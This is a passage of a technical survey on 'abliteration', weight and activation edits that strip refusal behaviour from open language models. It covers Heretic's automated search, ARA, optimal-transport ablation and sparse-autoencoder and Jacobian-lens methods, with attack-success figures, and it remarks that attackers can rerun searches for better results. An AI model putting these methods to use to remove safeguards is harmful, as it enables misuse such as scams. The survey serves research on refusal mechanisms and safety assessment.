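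The curve is limited to one peak for each type of matrix. If refusal depended on attention at layers 10 and 50 but not in between, a curve strong enough at both would also edit the layers between them.

### Two scores for each setting

To test a setting, Heretic applies the edit to the original model and computes two scores. The first is the number of answers to 100 harmful prompts that contain a typical refusal phrase near the beginning. The second is the first-token KL divergence on 100 harmless prompts. Both should be low, but a stronger edit often lowers the first and raises the second.

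Consider three trials:

- A leaves 8 refusals at a divergence of 0.08.
- B leaves 10 refusals at 0.2.
- C leaves 3 refusals at 0.4.

Trial A has fewer refusals and a lower divergence than trial B, so A dominates B and there is no reason to choose B. Neither A nor C dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of trials that no other trial dominates, here A and C.

Choosing between A and C requires a judgement about how much divergence is acceptable. If the two scores are added together, the choice depends on their weights. With equal weights, the share of refusals plus the divergence is 0.16 for A and 0.43 for C, which favours A. If refusals count ten times as much, the totals are 0.88 and 0.70, which favours C. Young avoided the weighting by limiting the divergence to 0.1 and taking the trial with the fewest refusals within that limit, which here is A. When Heretic runs unattended, it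 takes the trial with the fewest refusals by default, whatever the divergence, which here would be C.

The limit can greatly affect how many refusals remain. The table shows how many of the 100 prompts used in the search were still refused with the best MPOA setting under each of three limits.

| Model | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 89 | 74 | 46 |
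| OLMo-2-32B | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 60 | 13 | 4 |

At a divergence limit of 0.05, OLMo-2-32B looks like the easiest of the four models to edit, but at 0.2 it is the second hardest. Its count is the same at both limits because only one of its trials had a divergence above 0.1. A claim that a model resists abliteration therefore needs to include the divergence limit.

A search can't help if no setting of the chosen kind of edit both reduces refusals and keeps divergence low. When Young searched for a plain difference-in-means edit of Gemma-4-31B, every trial with a divergence below 3 left at least 98 refusals. Refusals fell only at divergences above 3, thirty times his limit, where the edited model behaves very differently from the original.

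### How the search proposes settings

Heretic chooses the first settings at random, as it did for 30 of the 100 trials in Young's study. It chooses the rest with a tree-structured Parzen estimator, a general method for tuning machine-learning systems that Bergstra and colleagues introduced in 2011.

The estimator divides past trials into a small group of good ones and a larger group of all the others. When there are two scores, the good group is roughly the trials that few or no others dominate. The estimator then works out how densely each group covers the range of possible settings, and favours a new setting x for which

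(density of good trials at x) / (density of other trials at x)

is high. A Parzen estimate of density places a small bump at each past trial and adds the bumps up. The method is "tree-structured" because some settings apply only when another has a certain value. The position that supplies a shared direction, for instance, means nothing if each layer uses its own.

As a simplified example, suppose the only setting is the layer where the curve peaks, and the density at a layer is the share of a group's trials that peaked within two layers of it. Three good trials peaked at layers 18, 20 and 21. Seven others peaked at layers 3, 8, 12, 17, 25, 28 and 31. At layer 19, the density is 3/3 for the good trials and 1/7 for the others, a ratio of 7. At layer 16, it is 1/3 against 1/7, a ratio of about 2.3. At layer 26, the ratio is zero because no good trial peaked within two layers. Of these three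 candidates, the estimator would try layer 19 next.

Heretic's version handles the settings jointly, so it can find combinations such as a high peak that works only when the curve is narrow.

It is less clear how much the estimator adds to random sampling. If all 100 trials were random, the best one would be among the first 30 about 30% of the time. In Young's 24 direction-based searches on the larger models, the selected trial was one of the 30 random ones in 7 cases (29%), which gives no sign that a guided trial was more likely than a random one to be selected. This check is rough, because it ignores how much the later trials improved on the earlier ones and every search started from the same random seed.

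The searches for MPOA on Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B, which have the same number of layers, shared a seed and happened to select the same random draw. With the same layers and strengths, the edited Qwen model refused 14% of a separate set of harmful prompts and the edited Olmo model refused 65%, so the gap came from differences between the models.

### What the search costs and gains

Heretic ran on all 16 models in Young's 2025 comparison, including one that uses a recurrent design. An older tool that depends on a library of supported architectures ran on only five. With 50 trials, Heretic took between 30 and 110 minutes for a model of 7 to 15 billion parameters, while the single-pass tool DECCP took about two minutes. In the later study, 100 trials took a median of 18 minutes on models of 22 to 32 billion parameters, but the graphics processor was newer and larger.

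The extra time did not reliably make the edit less damaging. Heretic impaired Yi-1.5-9B's mathematics, and Heretic's first-token divergence ranged from 0.043 to 1.646 across eight models. On the three models with complete benchmark results, two single-pass tools changed the average GSM8K score by less than 0.3 points.

The Olmo results of Evseev and colleagues are more favourable to tuning, since Heretic preserved the model's mathematical ability and the plain difference-in-means edit destroyed it. But the plain edit used a strength of 3, which few people would choose by hand. The comparison shows that a search can avoid a very bad setting, but gives little evidence of how a search compares with a sensible manual choice.

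### Overfitting to the search prompts

An automated search uses the same refusal count to guide its proposals and to pick the winner. The count is noisy, so the trial with the lowest count was probably lucky as well as good. If 20 equally good settings each leave a 20% chance of refusal on any prompt, their counts over 100 prompts will scatter around 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If the counts vary independently, the lowest will average about 12 or 13, although its setting is no better than the rest. In a real search all trials share the same prompts, so their errors are partly correlated and the bias should be smaller. However, the estimator also proposes new settings close to the lucky ones.

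Young's results allow two checks on this. First, he rescored 46 of the finished models on the same prompts. The refusal count rose by a median of one and stayed within two of the original for 37 models. Luck that disappears when one repeats the measurement was therefore a minor problem.

New prompts made more difference. For 42 edited models, Young compared the search counts with judged refusal on 972 new harmful prompts. The rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The search count is a fair guide to which edited models refuse a lot and which refuse little, but a poor way to choose between close competitors. The method with the fewest refusals in the search was also the best on the new prompts in only 7 of 12 sets of edits, where each set was made to one model with one seed.

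OLMo-2-32B is an extreme case:

| Method | Refusals on 100 search prompts | Refusal on new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 32 | 33.5 |
| ARA | 34 | 13.3 |
| MPOA | 36 | 3.6 |
| SOM ablation | 63 | 27.3 |

ARA fits its edit to an objective instead of removing a direction. Someone who chose among the four edits by their search counts would have picked the one that was least effective on the new prompts. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four methods left much less refusal on the new prompts than in the search. The two columns also differ in how they identify a refusal, and the unedited model refused 98 of the search prompts but only 83% of the new ones.

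### Results from a second seed

The random draws at the start of a search affect every later step. Young repeated ten searches with a second seed, covering five methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B. Refusal on the new prompts changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2.

In one of his comparisons, ARA left 14.2 points more refusal on the newer model than on the older one with the first seed, but the difference was zero with the second seed.

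Young estimates from these pairs that the refusal rate of a single search result has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The difference between two independent results then has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points, so two standard deviations is about 26 points. Many published differences between tuned edits are smaller than that and come from one search per edit.

The estimate is uncertain. Three of the ten repeated searches also processed the prompts in smaller batches because the hardware ran out of memory, and without them the standard deviation is 7.2 points. Young did not repeat the searches on his larger models, whose results may vary more or less. Differences between methods were more consistent across seeds than individual results were. On each of the two models, the choice of method accounted for about 90% of the variance in refusal rates across both seeds.

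Because of this variation, an attacker can run the search several times and keep the best result. A safety assessment of an open model that relies on a single run will therefore tend to understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

### Access without expertise

Automation has also made the edit possible for more people. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, says that removing a model's safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist. He says anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. The story reports that Heretic needs very little input and can finish within minutes.

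Schwartz's claim can be true only for small models. Young's 4- and 7-billion-parameter models fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, but the weights of Qwen2.5-32B alone take 65 GB at full precision, and he rented servers for the larger searches. Renting a server still takes far less expertise than designing an edit by hand.

At the time of the story, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models outnumbered those stripped of safeguards by other methods.

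It is hard to say how much of this tenfold growth is due to automation. Abliteration was already spreading before Heretic existed, and according to Alice the tool's popularity rose mainly from February 2026. The number of listings is also a poor measure of how many people use the models, since one person can upload many versions of the same model. Young's 2026 study alone produced 46 edited versions of ten models, not counting the repeated searches.

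Evidence of how people use these models is mostly anecdotal, because they run them on their own computers, where the developers can't observe them. WXXI News reports that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone who wanted an AI model's help with scam calls. It also mentions legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks. Weidmann compares AI models to search engines and regards criminal use as a consequence of their being tools. He objects to a few companies deciding what models may say, and is working to keep Heretic available in case hosting sites start to remove abliterated models. If they did, people could still make their own from the original weights.

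## Edits fitted to an objective instead of a direction

Heretic can tune the layers and strengths of a directional edit, but the result still depends on whether the direction captures what makes the model refuse. Two methods from 2026 instead fit a change that makes the model's internal responses to harmful prompts resemble its responses to harmless ones, without estimating a refusal direction. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) applies this change to the weights, while optimal-transport ablation applies it to the activations of a running model.

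Such a method targets the whole difference between the two responses, so its user doesn't need to know which part of it is refusal. But the difference also includes topic and tone, so the change may disturb those too.

### What ARA optimises

Weidmann, Heretic's developer, created ARA, which is now the tool's default method. He has not yet published a paper about it, but Young describes how it works.

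ARA edits the matrices that write attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream. For each matrix, it records the inputs and outputs on harmless and harmful prompts, 400 of each in Young's study. It then looks for a change to the matrix that keeps the harmless outputs where they were and moves the harmful outputs close to the harmless ones. Another term in the objective, which Young calls overcorrection, rewards moving the harmful outputs away from their original positions. Heretic's automated search sets the weight of each term and selects which layers to edit.

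ARA measures closeness by the average distance to the few nearest harmless outputs, not by the distance to the mean of all harmless outputs. Suppose each output is a single number, harmless prompts gave 0 and 2, and a harmful prompt gave 6. If only the nearest neighbour counts, moving the harmful output to 0 or 2 reduces its distance from 4 to 0. Moving it to the harmless mean, 1, leaves a distance of 1, because no harmless prompt produced that value. Overcorrection favours 0 over 2 because 0 is farther from the original output of 6.

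Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, ARA needs no example answers and fits one matrix at a time to recorded outputs instead of training the whole model. Because it fits each matrix separately, the calculation doesn't account for how an edit in one layer changes the inputs to the next. It also assumes that each row of the matrix is rescaled to its original length, but the saved model skips that rescaling. A 100-trial search with ARA took a median of 81 minutes on Young's larger models, compared with 18 minutes for directional methods.

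### What a fitted change can reach

By default, ARA's change to each matrix has rank 50, while the directional edits in Young's comparison had ranks from 1 to 6. A rank-1 change measures one feature of the input and adjusts the output along one direction. In the earlier example where harmful prompts produce either (3, 0) or (0, 3), removing one direction was not enough, but a rank-2 change can correct both coordinates.

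The objective also matters, whatever the rank. Suppose a coordinate is normally 5 on harmless prompts but 0 on harmful ones, and the model refuses when it is low. Ablating that coordinate would set it to 0 on every prompt and make the model refuse harmless requests. A fitted edit could instead add 5 to the coordinate whenever some other feature, found only on harmful prompts, is present. This edit has rank 1, but directional ablation can't produce it, because ablation can only scale down or reverse what the matrix already writes along the chosen direction.

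Young considers ARA able to affect any refusal mechanism that these outputs carry, up to the limit set by the rank. The change is also limited by being linear. If it leaves the outputs for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, it must also leave the output for (1, 1) unchanged. ARA therefore can't use this matrix to stop a refusal that depends on two features occurring together without also disturbing prompts that have only one of them. To do that, it would have to act at a layer where the model already represents the combination as a separate feature.

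### Thin evidence for ARA

Weidmann says that older models "can usually be decensored quite easily with standard abliteration", but that directional ablation "tends to be woefully inadequate" on the latest generation. Young quotes these remarks from an unreviewed proposal in Heretic's code repository. Weidmann reports there that ARA left fewer refusals on one model, gpt-oss-20b, than any directional method, with a lower KL divergence. A result on one model can't establish a trend across generations, and Young's independent test supported the claim in some model families but not in others.

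ARA may also overfit its prompts. With only 800 prompts and 5,120 input coordinates, an unrestricted linear change to a matrix could usually fit each prompt separately. The rank limit makes this harder, but the objective still rewards closeness to particular recorded outputs. Young raises overfitting as a possibility but did not test for it directly. His ARA edit of OLMo-2-32B shows no obvious sign of it, since the edited model refused a smaller share of new prompts than of the search prompts.

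ARA results can be hard to reproduce. Heretic refits the ARA edit when it saves the chosen model. When Young saved the model on different hardware from the search, the refusal count on the 100 search prompts shifted by 5 to 9, compared with at most 2 on the same machine. An unreviewed report on an ARA edit of Qwen3.8-27B gives 0 refusals out of 100, but Young's two runs with the same default settings had 59 and 63 refusals.

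### Matching means or whole distributions

ARA's objective doesn't require the edited harmful outputs to vary as much as the harmless ones do, so ARA could send every harmful output to the same point. In *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026) set the stricter aim of giving harmful activations the same distribution as harmless ones. Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that finds how to turn one distribution into another while minimizing a chosen quantity, which here is the average squared distance that the activations move.

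In one dimension, suppose harmful activations follow a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and harmless ones follow a narrower curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Matching the means alone subtracts 8 from every harmful activation. The two curves then have the same centre, but the harmful one is still four times as wide. Matching the spread as well requires the map

T(x) = 2 + (1/4)(x − 10)

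The table compares these maps with plain ablation and the affine edit of Marshall and colleagues.

| Harmful activation | Means matched | Means and spread matched | Plain ablation | Affine edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 14 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If the model refuses whenever the activation exceeds 5, matching only the means leaves about 23% of harmful prompts above the threshold, and matching the spread too leaves about 0.1%. Plain ablation and the affine edit leave none, so removing refusal in this example doesn't require matching the spread. But matching the spread makes the new activations vary as harmless ones do, while those two edits give them all the same value. Brugere and colleagues write that optimal transport removes refusal that "mean-only ablation" leaves recoverable. In this example, shifting the mean leaves some refusal, but ablation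 does not. They did not include optimal transport among the attacks they tested.

With more dimensions, the map must also match covariances, which describe how coordinates vary together. If both distributions are Gaussian (multidimensional bell curves), an exact formula gives the map that moves the activations the least. It multiplies each activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. When the covariances are equal, the map only shifts the mean. Nanfack and colleagues had too few prompts to estimate covariances in thousands of dimensions, so they matched them only along the few directions in which the activations varied most.

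As printed, their formula for applying the result to the full activation replaces everything outside those few directions with the harmless mean, which would erase most of the information about the text. In an appendix, they state instead that the map leaves the other directions unchanged. The edited models' fluent answers suggest that the experiments used such a map, but Young found no public code to confirm this.

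### Gains from optimal transport

Nanfack and colleagues tested six chat models on 159 HarmBench prompts and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. One baseline removed the difference-in-means direction at every layer. The other, AcT (Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), matches the two distributions separately for each coordinate, so it doesn't account for how coordinates vary together.

Attack success rate (%), averaged over four seeds:

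| Model | No edit | Difference in means | AcT | Transport, 1 layer | Transport, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 70.7 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.3 | 46.5 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 79.4 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.1 | 79.5 | 60.0 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.8 | 57.6 | 35.2 | 45.8 | 75.9 |

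Transport at two layers beat the better baseline by about 4 to 18 points. At one layer, its lead over AcT on the Llama models was about 2 points or less, which is within the margin of error. Some of the figures for Qwen2.5-14B are doubtful. The paper's text gives the model's one-layer result as 69.8%, which would be worse than the difference in means. The model's two-layer result, including the standard error, is identical to Llama-2-13B's to two decimal places, which may be a copying mistake.

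The two-layer edit sometimes did more damage than the baselines. On Llama-2-7B it raised perplexity on general text (a measure of how poorly the model predicts it) from 9.2 to 15.9, while removing the difference in means left perplexity almost unchanged. On Llama-2-13B it raised perplexity only from 8.0 to 9.4. Even the one-layer edit lowered Llama-2-13B's GSM8K score from 28.0% to 21.4%. The paper gives no benchmark scores for the baseline edits, so it is unclear whether they would have done less harm.

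When the team applied transport at layer 38 of 40 in Llama-2-13B, the classifier counted 82% of the answers as harmful, although the model was just repeating "Sure". Perplexity was 14.9. The two-layer edit of Llama-2-7B had a higher perplexity, so some of its successes may be poor answers too, although the two models' perplexities are not strictly comparable.

These experiments don't establish that the improvement comes from matching covariances. The paper doesn't report the most direct control, which would shift only the mean at the same layers. Varying the number of matched directions gives some indication. On Llama-2-13B, attack success was 81.1% with one direction, 82.4% with two and 76.1% with ten, where perplexity rose to 45. A single direction has no correlations to match, so matching correlations between directions added little on this model. On Qwen2.5-14B, going from one direction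 to five raised success from 73.6% to 81.8%, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.2.

Optimal-transport ablation is also not yet a form of abliteration, because building it into the weights would require a bias term, as with the affine edit.

### The rank of an edit and the dimension of refusal

If ARA succeeds on a model where directional edits fail, one possible explanation is that refusal occupies many dimensions. Young cautions that such a comparison can't establish this, because the methods also differ in their objectives and in the settings they search. His limit on KL divergence also affected the methods unequally, since a looser limit would have allowed an edit with fewer refusals in all eight of the main ARA searches but in only 15 of the 24 directional ones. The directional edit may also have failed because it used a poor estimate of a single direction.

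An edit can have a higher rank than the refusal mechanism it suppresses. Suppose harmful prompts produce outputs of (3, 5) or (3, −5), harmless prompts produce (0, 0), and only the first coordinate controls refusal. Refusal is one-dimensional here, but making the harmful outputs match the harmless ones takes a rank-2 change because the second coordinate, which might represent topic, also has to change.

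A successful edit shows that a linear change to the chosen matrices is enough to suppress refusal on the tested prompts. If the model keeps its other abilities, the edit also shows that refusal can be separated from them to that extent. The success of optimal transport along a single direction is compatible with the view that one dimension can control refusal.

Nanfack and colleagues also conclude that refusal may be localised, because transport worked best at about 40 to 60% of the model's depth. However, an edit can work at a layer that only passes on a signal from earlier layers. In Llama-2-13B, attack success rose from 40% at layer 14 to 82% at layer 17 and stayed above 70% at every later layer tested. This suggests that the signal forms by about layer 17 and remains available afterwards, but it does not suggest that those layers contain the whole mechanism.

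Young ran ARA only at rank 50. Fitting its objective at several ranks, with the same prompts, search and limit on damage, would isolate the effect of rank. A failure at rank 1 would still be hard to interpret. In the example with (3, 5) and (3, −5), the best rank-1 fit would correct the second coordinate, where the gap is larger, and leave refusal in place. A success would be clearer evidence, because it would mean that changing one dimension of each matrix's output was enough to remove refusal.

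## Sparse features and token-based directions as targets

ARA and optimal transport act on the whole difference between harmful and harmless prompts, including topic and tone. Other researchers have tried to split each activation into interpretable parts and change only those that matter for refusal. Sparse autoencoders learn such parts from a model's activations. A newer technique, the Jacobian lens, derives a direction for each token the model could output.

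### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations and then rebuild them. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Each number gives the strength of one feature, and each feature i has its own direction dᵢ. The decoder adds the features back together:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b + ε

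Here b is a constant vector and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the features do not reproduce. Training keeps this error small while allowing only a few features to be active at a time. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has coordinates. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used 24,576 features for an activation with 3,072 coordinates, with at most 32 features active at once.

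Suppose the activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has three features: weapons, with direction (1, 0); cooking, with direction (0, 1); and refusing, with direction (0.6, 0.8). A request about weapons activates the weapons feature at 1 and the refusing feature at 2, which gives

1 · (1, 0) + 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)

A request for a recipe activates only the cooking feature, at 1, which gives (0, 1). The difference between the two activations, (2.2, 0.6), mixes refusing with both subjects, and its cosine similarity with the refusing direction is only 0.79. Ablating this difference direction turns both activations into (−0.25, 0.93), so the weapons request's activation is now much like that of a recipe request. Setting the refusing feature to zero instead turns (2.2, 1.6) into (1, 0), which is the weapons request without the refusal. The recipe request doesn't change, because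 its refusing feature was already zero.

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) tests features by setting them to zero. Researchers can also set a feature to another value c. If they add the reconstruction error back, the activation changes by exactly (c − zᵢ)dᵢ.

### Turning refusal up

O'Brien and colleagues amplified refusal features, rather than removing them, to make models refuse more. They trained an autoencoder on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. To find candidates, they took the model's refusal of a single harmful request and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two of its tokens. They then fixed each feature's activation at 12, one feature at a time, and counted refusals on 250 prompts from the Wild Guard test set. Features 22373 and 20528 raised refusal the most.

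The table shows the results on the full test set, in per cent.

| Features fixed | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 76.9 |
| Both at 12 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 26.0 | 8.3 |

With both features at 12, the model did barely better on MMLU than random guessing among four options. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so the model was getting questions wrong rather than declining them. The autoencoder's reconstruction didn't cause the low score, since passing activations through it without changing any feature left MMLU at 66.5% and raised GSM8K to 85.7%.

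They suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general ability. But amplifying a feature for Western philosophy sometimes reduced benchmark scores even more than amplifying refusal did, so fixing almost any feature at a high value might do similar damage. Lower values did much less damage. With both refusal features set to 4, MMLU was 65.8% and GSM8K 84.5%, while the success rate of GCG, an attack that optimises a prompt's text, fell from 53.8% to 13%.

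A smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off. Fixing one feature at 2.5 raised refusal of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered the GSM8K score from 78.9% to 60.7%. The 60.65% over-refusal rate in the main results table for a second test set, up from 8%, is probably a copying mistake. It is identical to the GSM8K score beside it, and the appendix gives 8% for the same setting.

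These losses are a poor estimate of the losses from removing refusal, because amplification forces the feature onto every prompt, whereas setting it to zero changes only activations where it was already present.

### Turning refusal down

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested removal on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used existing autoencoders covering many layers. To choose features, they kept the 10 at each layer whose directions were closest to the difference-in-means direction, then estimated how much each one influenced the start of the answer.

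For the second step, Yeo and colleagues compared the probability of "I", which often begins a refusal, with that of the first token the model produces when the refusal direction is ablated. They estimated each feature's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the rate at which the activation affects this comparison. Suppose ablation lowers a feature from 2 to 0.5, and each unit of the feature reduces the answer's lead over "I" by 0.2. The estimated effect is (0.5 − 2) · (−0.2) = 0.3 in favour of answering. This method needs far less computation than changing thousands of features one by one. For each prompt, they kept the 20 features with the largest estimated effects.

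They multiplied the activations of these features by −3 in Gemma and −1 in Llama, which reverses the features instead of erasing them. In the earlier example, multiplying the refusing feature by −1 would turn (2.2, 1.6) into (−0.2, −1.6). A classifier then judged the answers to 100 prompts from each of three harmful test sets. Features chosen by both steps suppressed refusal in both models. Features chosen only for their similarity to the refusal direction failed on Gemma. Features chosen only by estimated effect did poorly in general, and in Gemma they often concerned unrelated subjects such as creativity or programming syntax.

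Conversely, setting the features to positive values made both models refuse harmless instructions. The main weakness of the removal test is that the team selected features on the same prompts they used for evaluation. The test therefore shows that the features influence refusal on those prompts, but not how well a fixed set would work on new ones.

The side effects give only partial support to the idea that features separate refusal from its neighbours better than a mean difference does.

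| Model and benchmark | Unedited (%) | Direction ablated (%) | Features reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 62.2 | 59.8 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC | 73.7 | 69.4 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.7 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 81.7 | 81.1 | 77.6 |

On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the feature edit preserved more of Gemma's ability than ablating the direction did, but less of Llama's. It also made Llama worse at predicting its own answers to ordinary instructions, while ablating the direction had almost no effect. Yeo and colleagues say that refusal features are barely active on harmless prompts, so reversing them should have hardly affected these results. Some of the 20 features chosen for Llama were therefore probably active on ordinary text too. Automated descriptions of features in the Llama set mention advertising and phrases about food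 safety.

Yeo and colleagues also used the features to study how recognising harm leads to refusal. They selected features separately for seven categories of harmful request. The features common to all seven categories, 7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama, suppressed refusal more effectively than those specific to one category. They treated the common features as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Reversing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random sets 100 times as large.

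This agrees with the separation that Zhao and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal, and adds evidence that one drives the other. The division is rough, though, because some features that the team counted as harm appeared in several categories and concerned general ideas such as legality or consequences. Neither group was very close to the refusal direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.23 for refusal features and 0.19 for harm features. The single direction therefore appears to combine many features, including some that detect harm.

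### Features in later studies

Joad and colleagues used sparse features to look for components shared by the different kinds of refusal they studied. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts the model answered. A feature active on 80% of the refused prompts and 5% of the answered ones would score 0.75. They left out jailbroken answers and mistaken refusals, which would blur the contrast. A high score means that a feature accompanies refusal, and the researchers tested separately whether changing such features affects behaviour.

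*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks the refusal direction down further, using an autoencoder that describes each activation with 50 of 32,768 features. The direction split into features for hedging, official language, polite phrasing, first-person speech and apology, among others. Only one of these features produced the opening token that carried the causal effect. Much of a refusal direction may therefore encode the style of a refusal, and removing that part would make the model less polite without making it more compliant. But the study compared 147 refusals with 402 wrong answers, so the result may not apply to refusals of harmful requests.

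### What a dictionary can miss

The accuracy of a feature edit depends on the accuracy of the dictionary. The activation (2.2, 1.6) in the earlier example could also be described as 2.2 units of weapons and 1.6 of cooking, with no refusal. Both descriptions reconstruct it perfectly with two active features, so good reconstruction alone doesn't show which one matches the model's own computation.

An autoencoder's training data also affects how well it reconstructs the refusal direction. Yeo and colleagues used existing autoencoders trained on base models, before most refusal training. When they passed Gemma's refusal direction through one of these, the output had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original. Training the autoencoder further on chat data raised the similarity to 0.98. Reconstruction quality can also determine where researchers intervene. O'Brien and colleagues chose layer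 6 because their autoencoder had a far lower error there than at the other layers they tried, not because they had found that refusal forms there.

Features can also split. A small dictionary might have one feature for refusing, while a larger one has separate features for refusing weapons requests and refusing fraud. Setting one of these to zero would leave the other in place. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that finer features might allow more precise edits, but they also make it harder to find every feature that needs changing. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only 20 features may have left out relevant ones. Because they started from features near the difference-in-means direction, their method would also tend to miss any refusal mechanism that the direction misses.

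The largest obstacle for abliteration is that these edits act on a running model rather than on its weights. Ablating the feature's direction from the weights would make an edit permanent, but without the encoder to detect when the feature is active, the edit would also affect inputs where it is inactive. For example, ablating the refusing direction (0.6, 0.8) moves the recipe request from (0, 1) to (−0.48, 0.36), although the request contained no refusal. No other linear edit of the activations would work here either. As with ARA, a linear edit that leaves both weapons and cooking unchanged also leaves every combination of them unchanged, including refusing. Distributing the autoencoder with the model would keep the encoder available, but it would add a component to the model instead of editing its weights.

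### Directions for what the model could say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which works from the model's output to give every token a direction at each layer. The direction shows how activity at that layer makes the model more or less likely to say the token. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the paper for general readers.

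A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, J records how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes when each coordinate at an earlier layer changes slightly, averaged over many texts and token positions. Let u be the vector that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for a given token. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) sets out, the token's direction at the earlier layer is

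v = Jᵀu

Suppose adding 1 to the first coordinate at an earlier layer adds 1 to the first final coordinate and 0.5 to the second, while adding 1 to the second coordinate adds 2 to the second final coordinate. If the score for "sorry" is the second final coordinate, then u = (0, 1) at the final layer and v = (0.5, 2) at the earlier layer. Applying u at the earlier layer would miss the first coordinate's contribution. For small changes of a fixed size, moving along v raises the average score for "sorry" the most.

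The J-space describes an activation as a sum of a few token directions with non-negative weights. This decomposition resembles a sparse autoencoder's, except that each dictionary entry already corresponds to a token, so researchers don't have to work out what the entry represents.

Token directions can still overlap heavily. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that each one is a mixture of the same response channels, weighted by how strongly each channel affects the output. If J multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, two tokens with the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) get the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1). These have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so if one token is a refusal word, ablating its direction would also remove most of the other token's direction.

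Averaging can hide effects too. If a coordinate makes "sorry" more likely in one text and less likely by the same amount in another, the average rate is zero. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds the strongest effects in a small share of token-position pairs. It argues that the other, weaker pairs act as noise and proposes leaving them out of the average.

### A weight edit based on the J-space

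J-space ablation combines a Jacobian lens with the output vectors of words typical of refusals, and removes the resulting direction from the residual stream. Young describes the aim as isolating the part of the refusal signal that the model uses downstream. The original version removes the direction while the model runs, whereas Young built the removal into the weights. He used Heretic to search for the layers and strengths, under the same divergence limit as for his other edits. He could test only two small models, because they were the only candidate pair with lenses made for their chat versions.

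On Qwen2.5-7B, the edit reduced refusal of 972 harmful prompts from 72.1% to 52.6%, and on Qwen3.5-4B from 88.5% to 73.8%. It removed about a quarter of the refusals in the first model and a sixth in the second, less than any of the four other methods Young tried on them. These figures come from one search per model. The reductions of 19.5 and 14.7 points are about 2 and 1.6 times the standard deviation Young estimated between repeated searches, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

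Writing the directions into the weights is unlikely to be the only reason for the weak result, since Young notes that the method's developers also measured little removal with their run-time version. Another possible reason is that a refusal can begin in many ways. Suppose a model would open with "I" 60% of the time, "Unfortunately" 30% and "Sure" 10%. If an edit makes "I" impossible and the other two keep their relative probabilities, the model will open with "Unfortunately" 75% of the time. Including more refusal words would reduce this problem, but the lens would still miss any signal whose effect on those words varies with context and averages out. A difference in means can include such a signal, because it doesn't depend on how the signal later affects the output.

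## Fine-tuning to repair lost capability

Every refinement described so far changes the edit itself. Another option is to use ordinary fine-tuning after the edit to recover the benchmark scores the model lost, which practitioners call healing. This makes the process less simple than abliteration alone.

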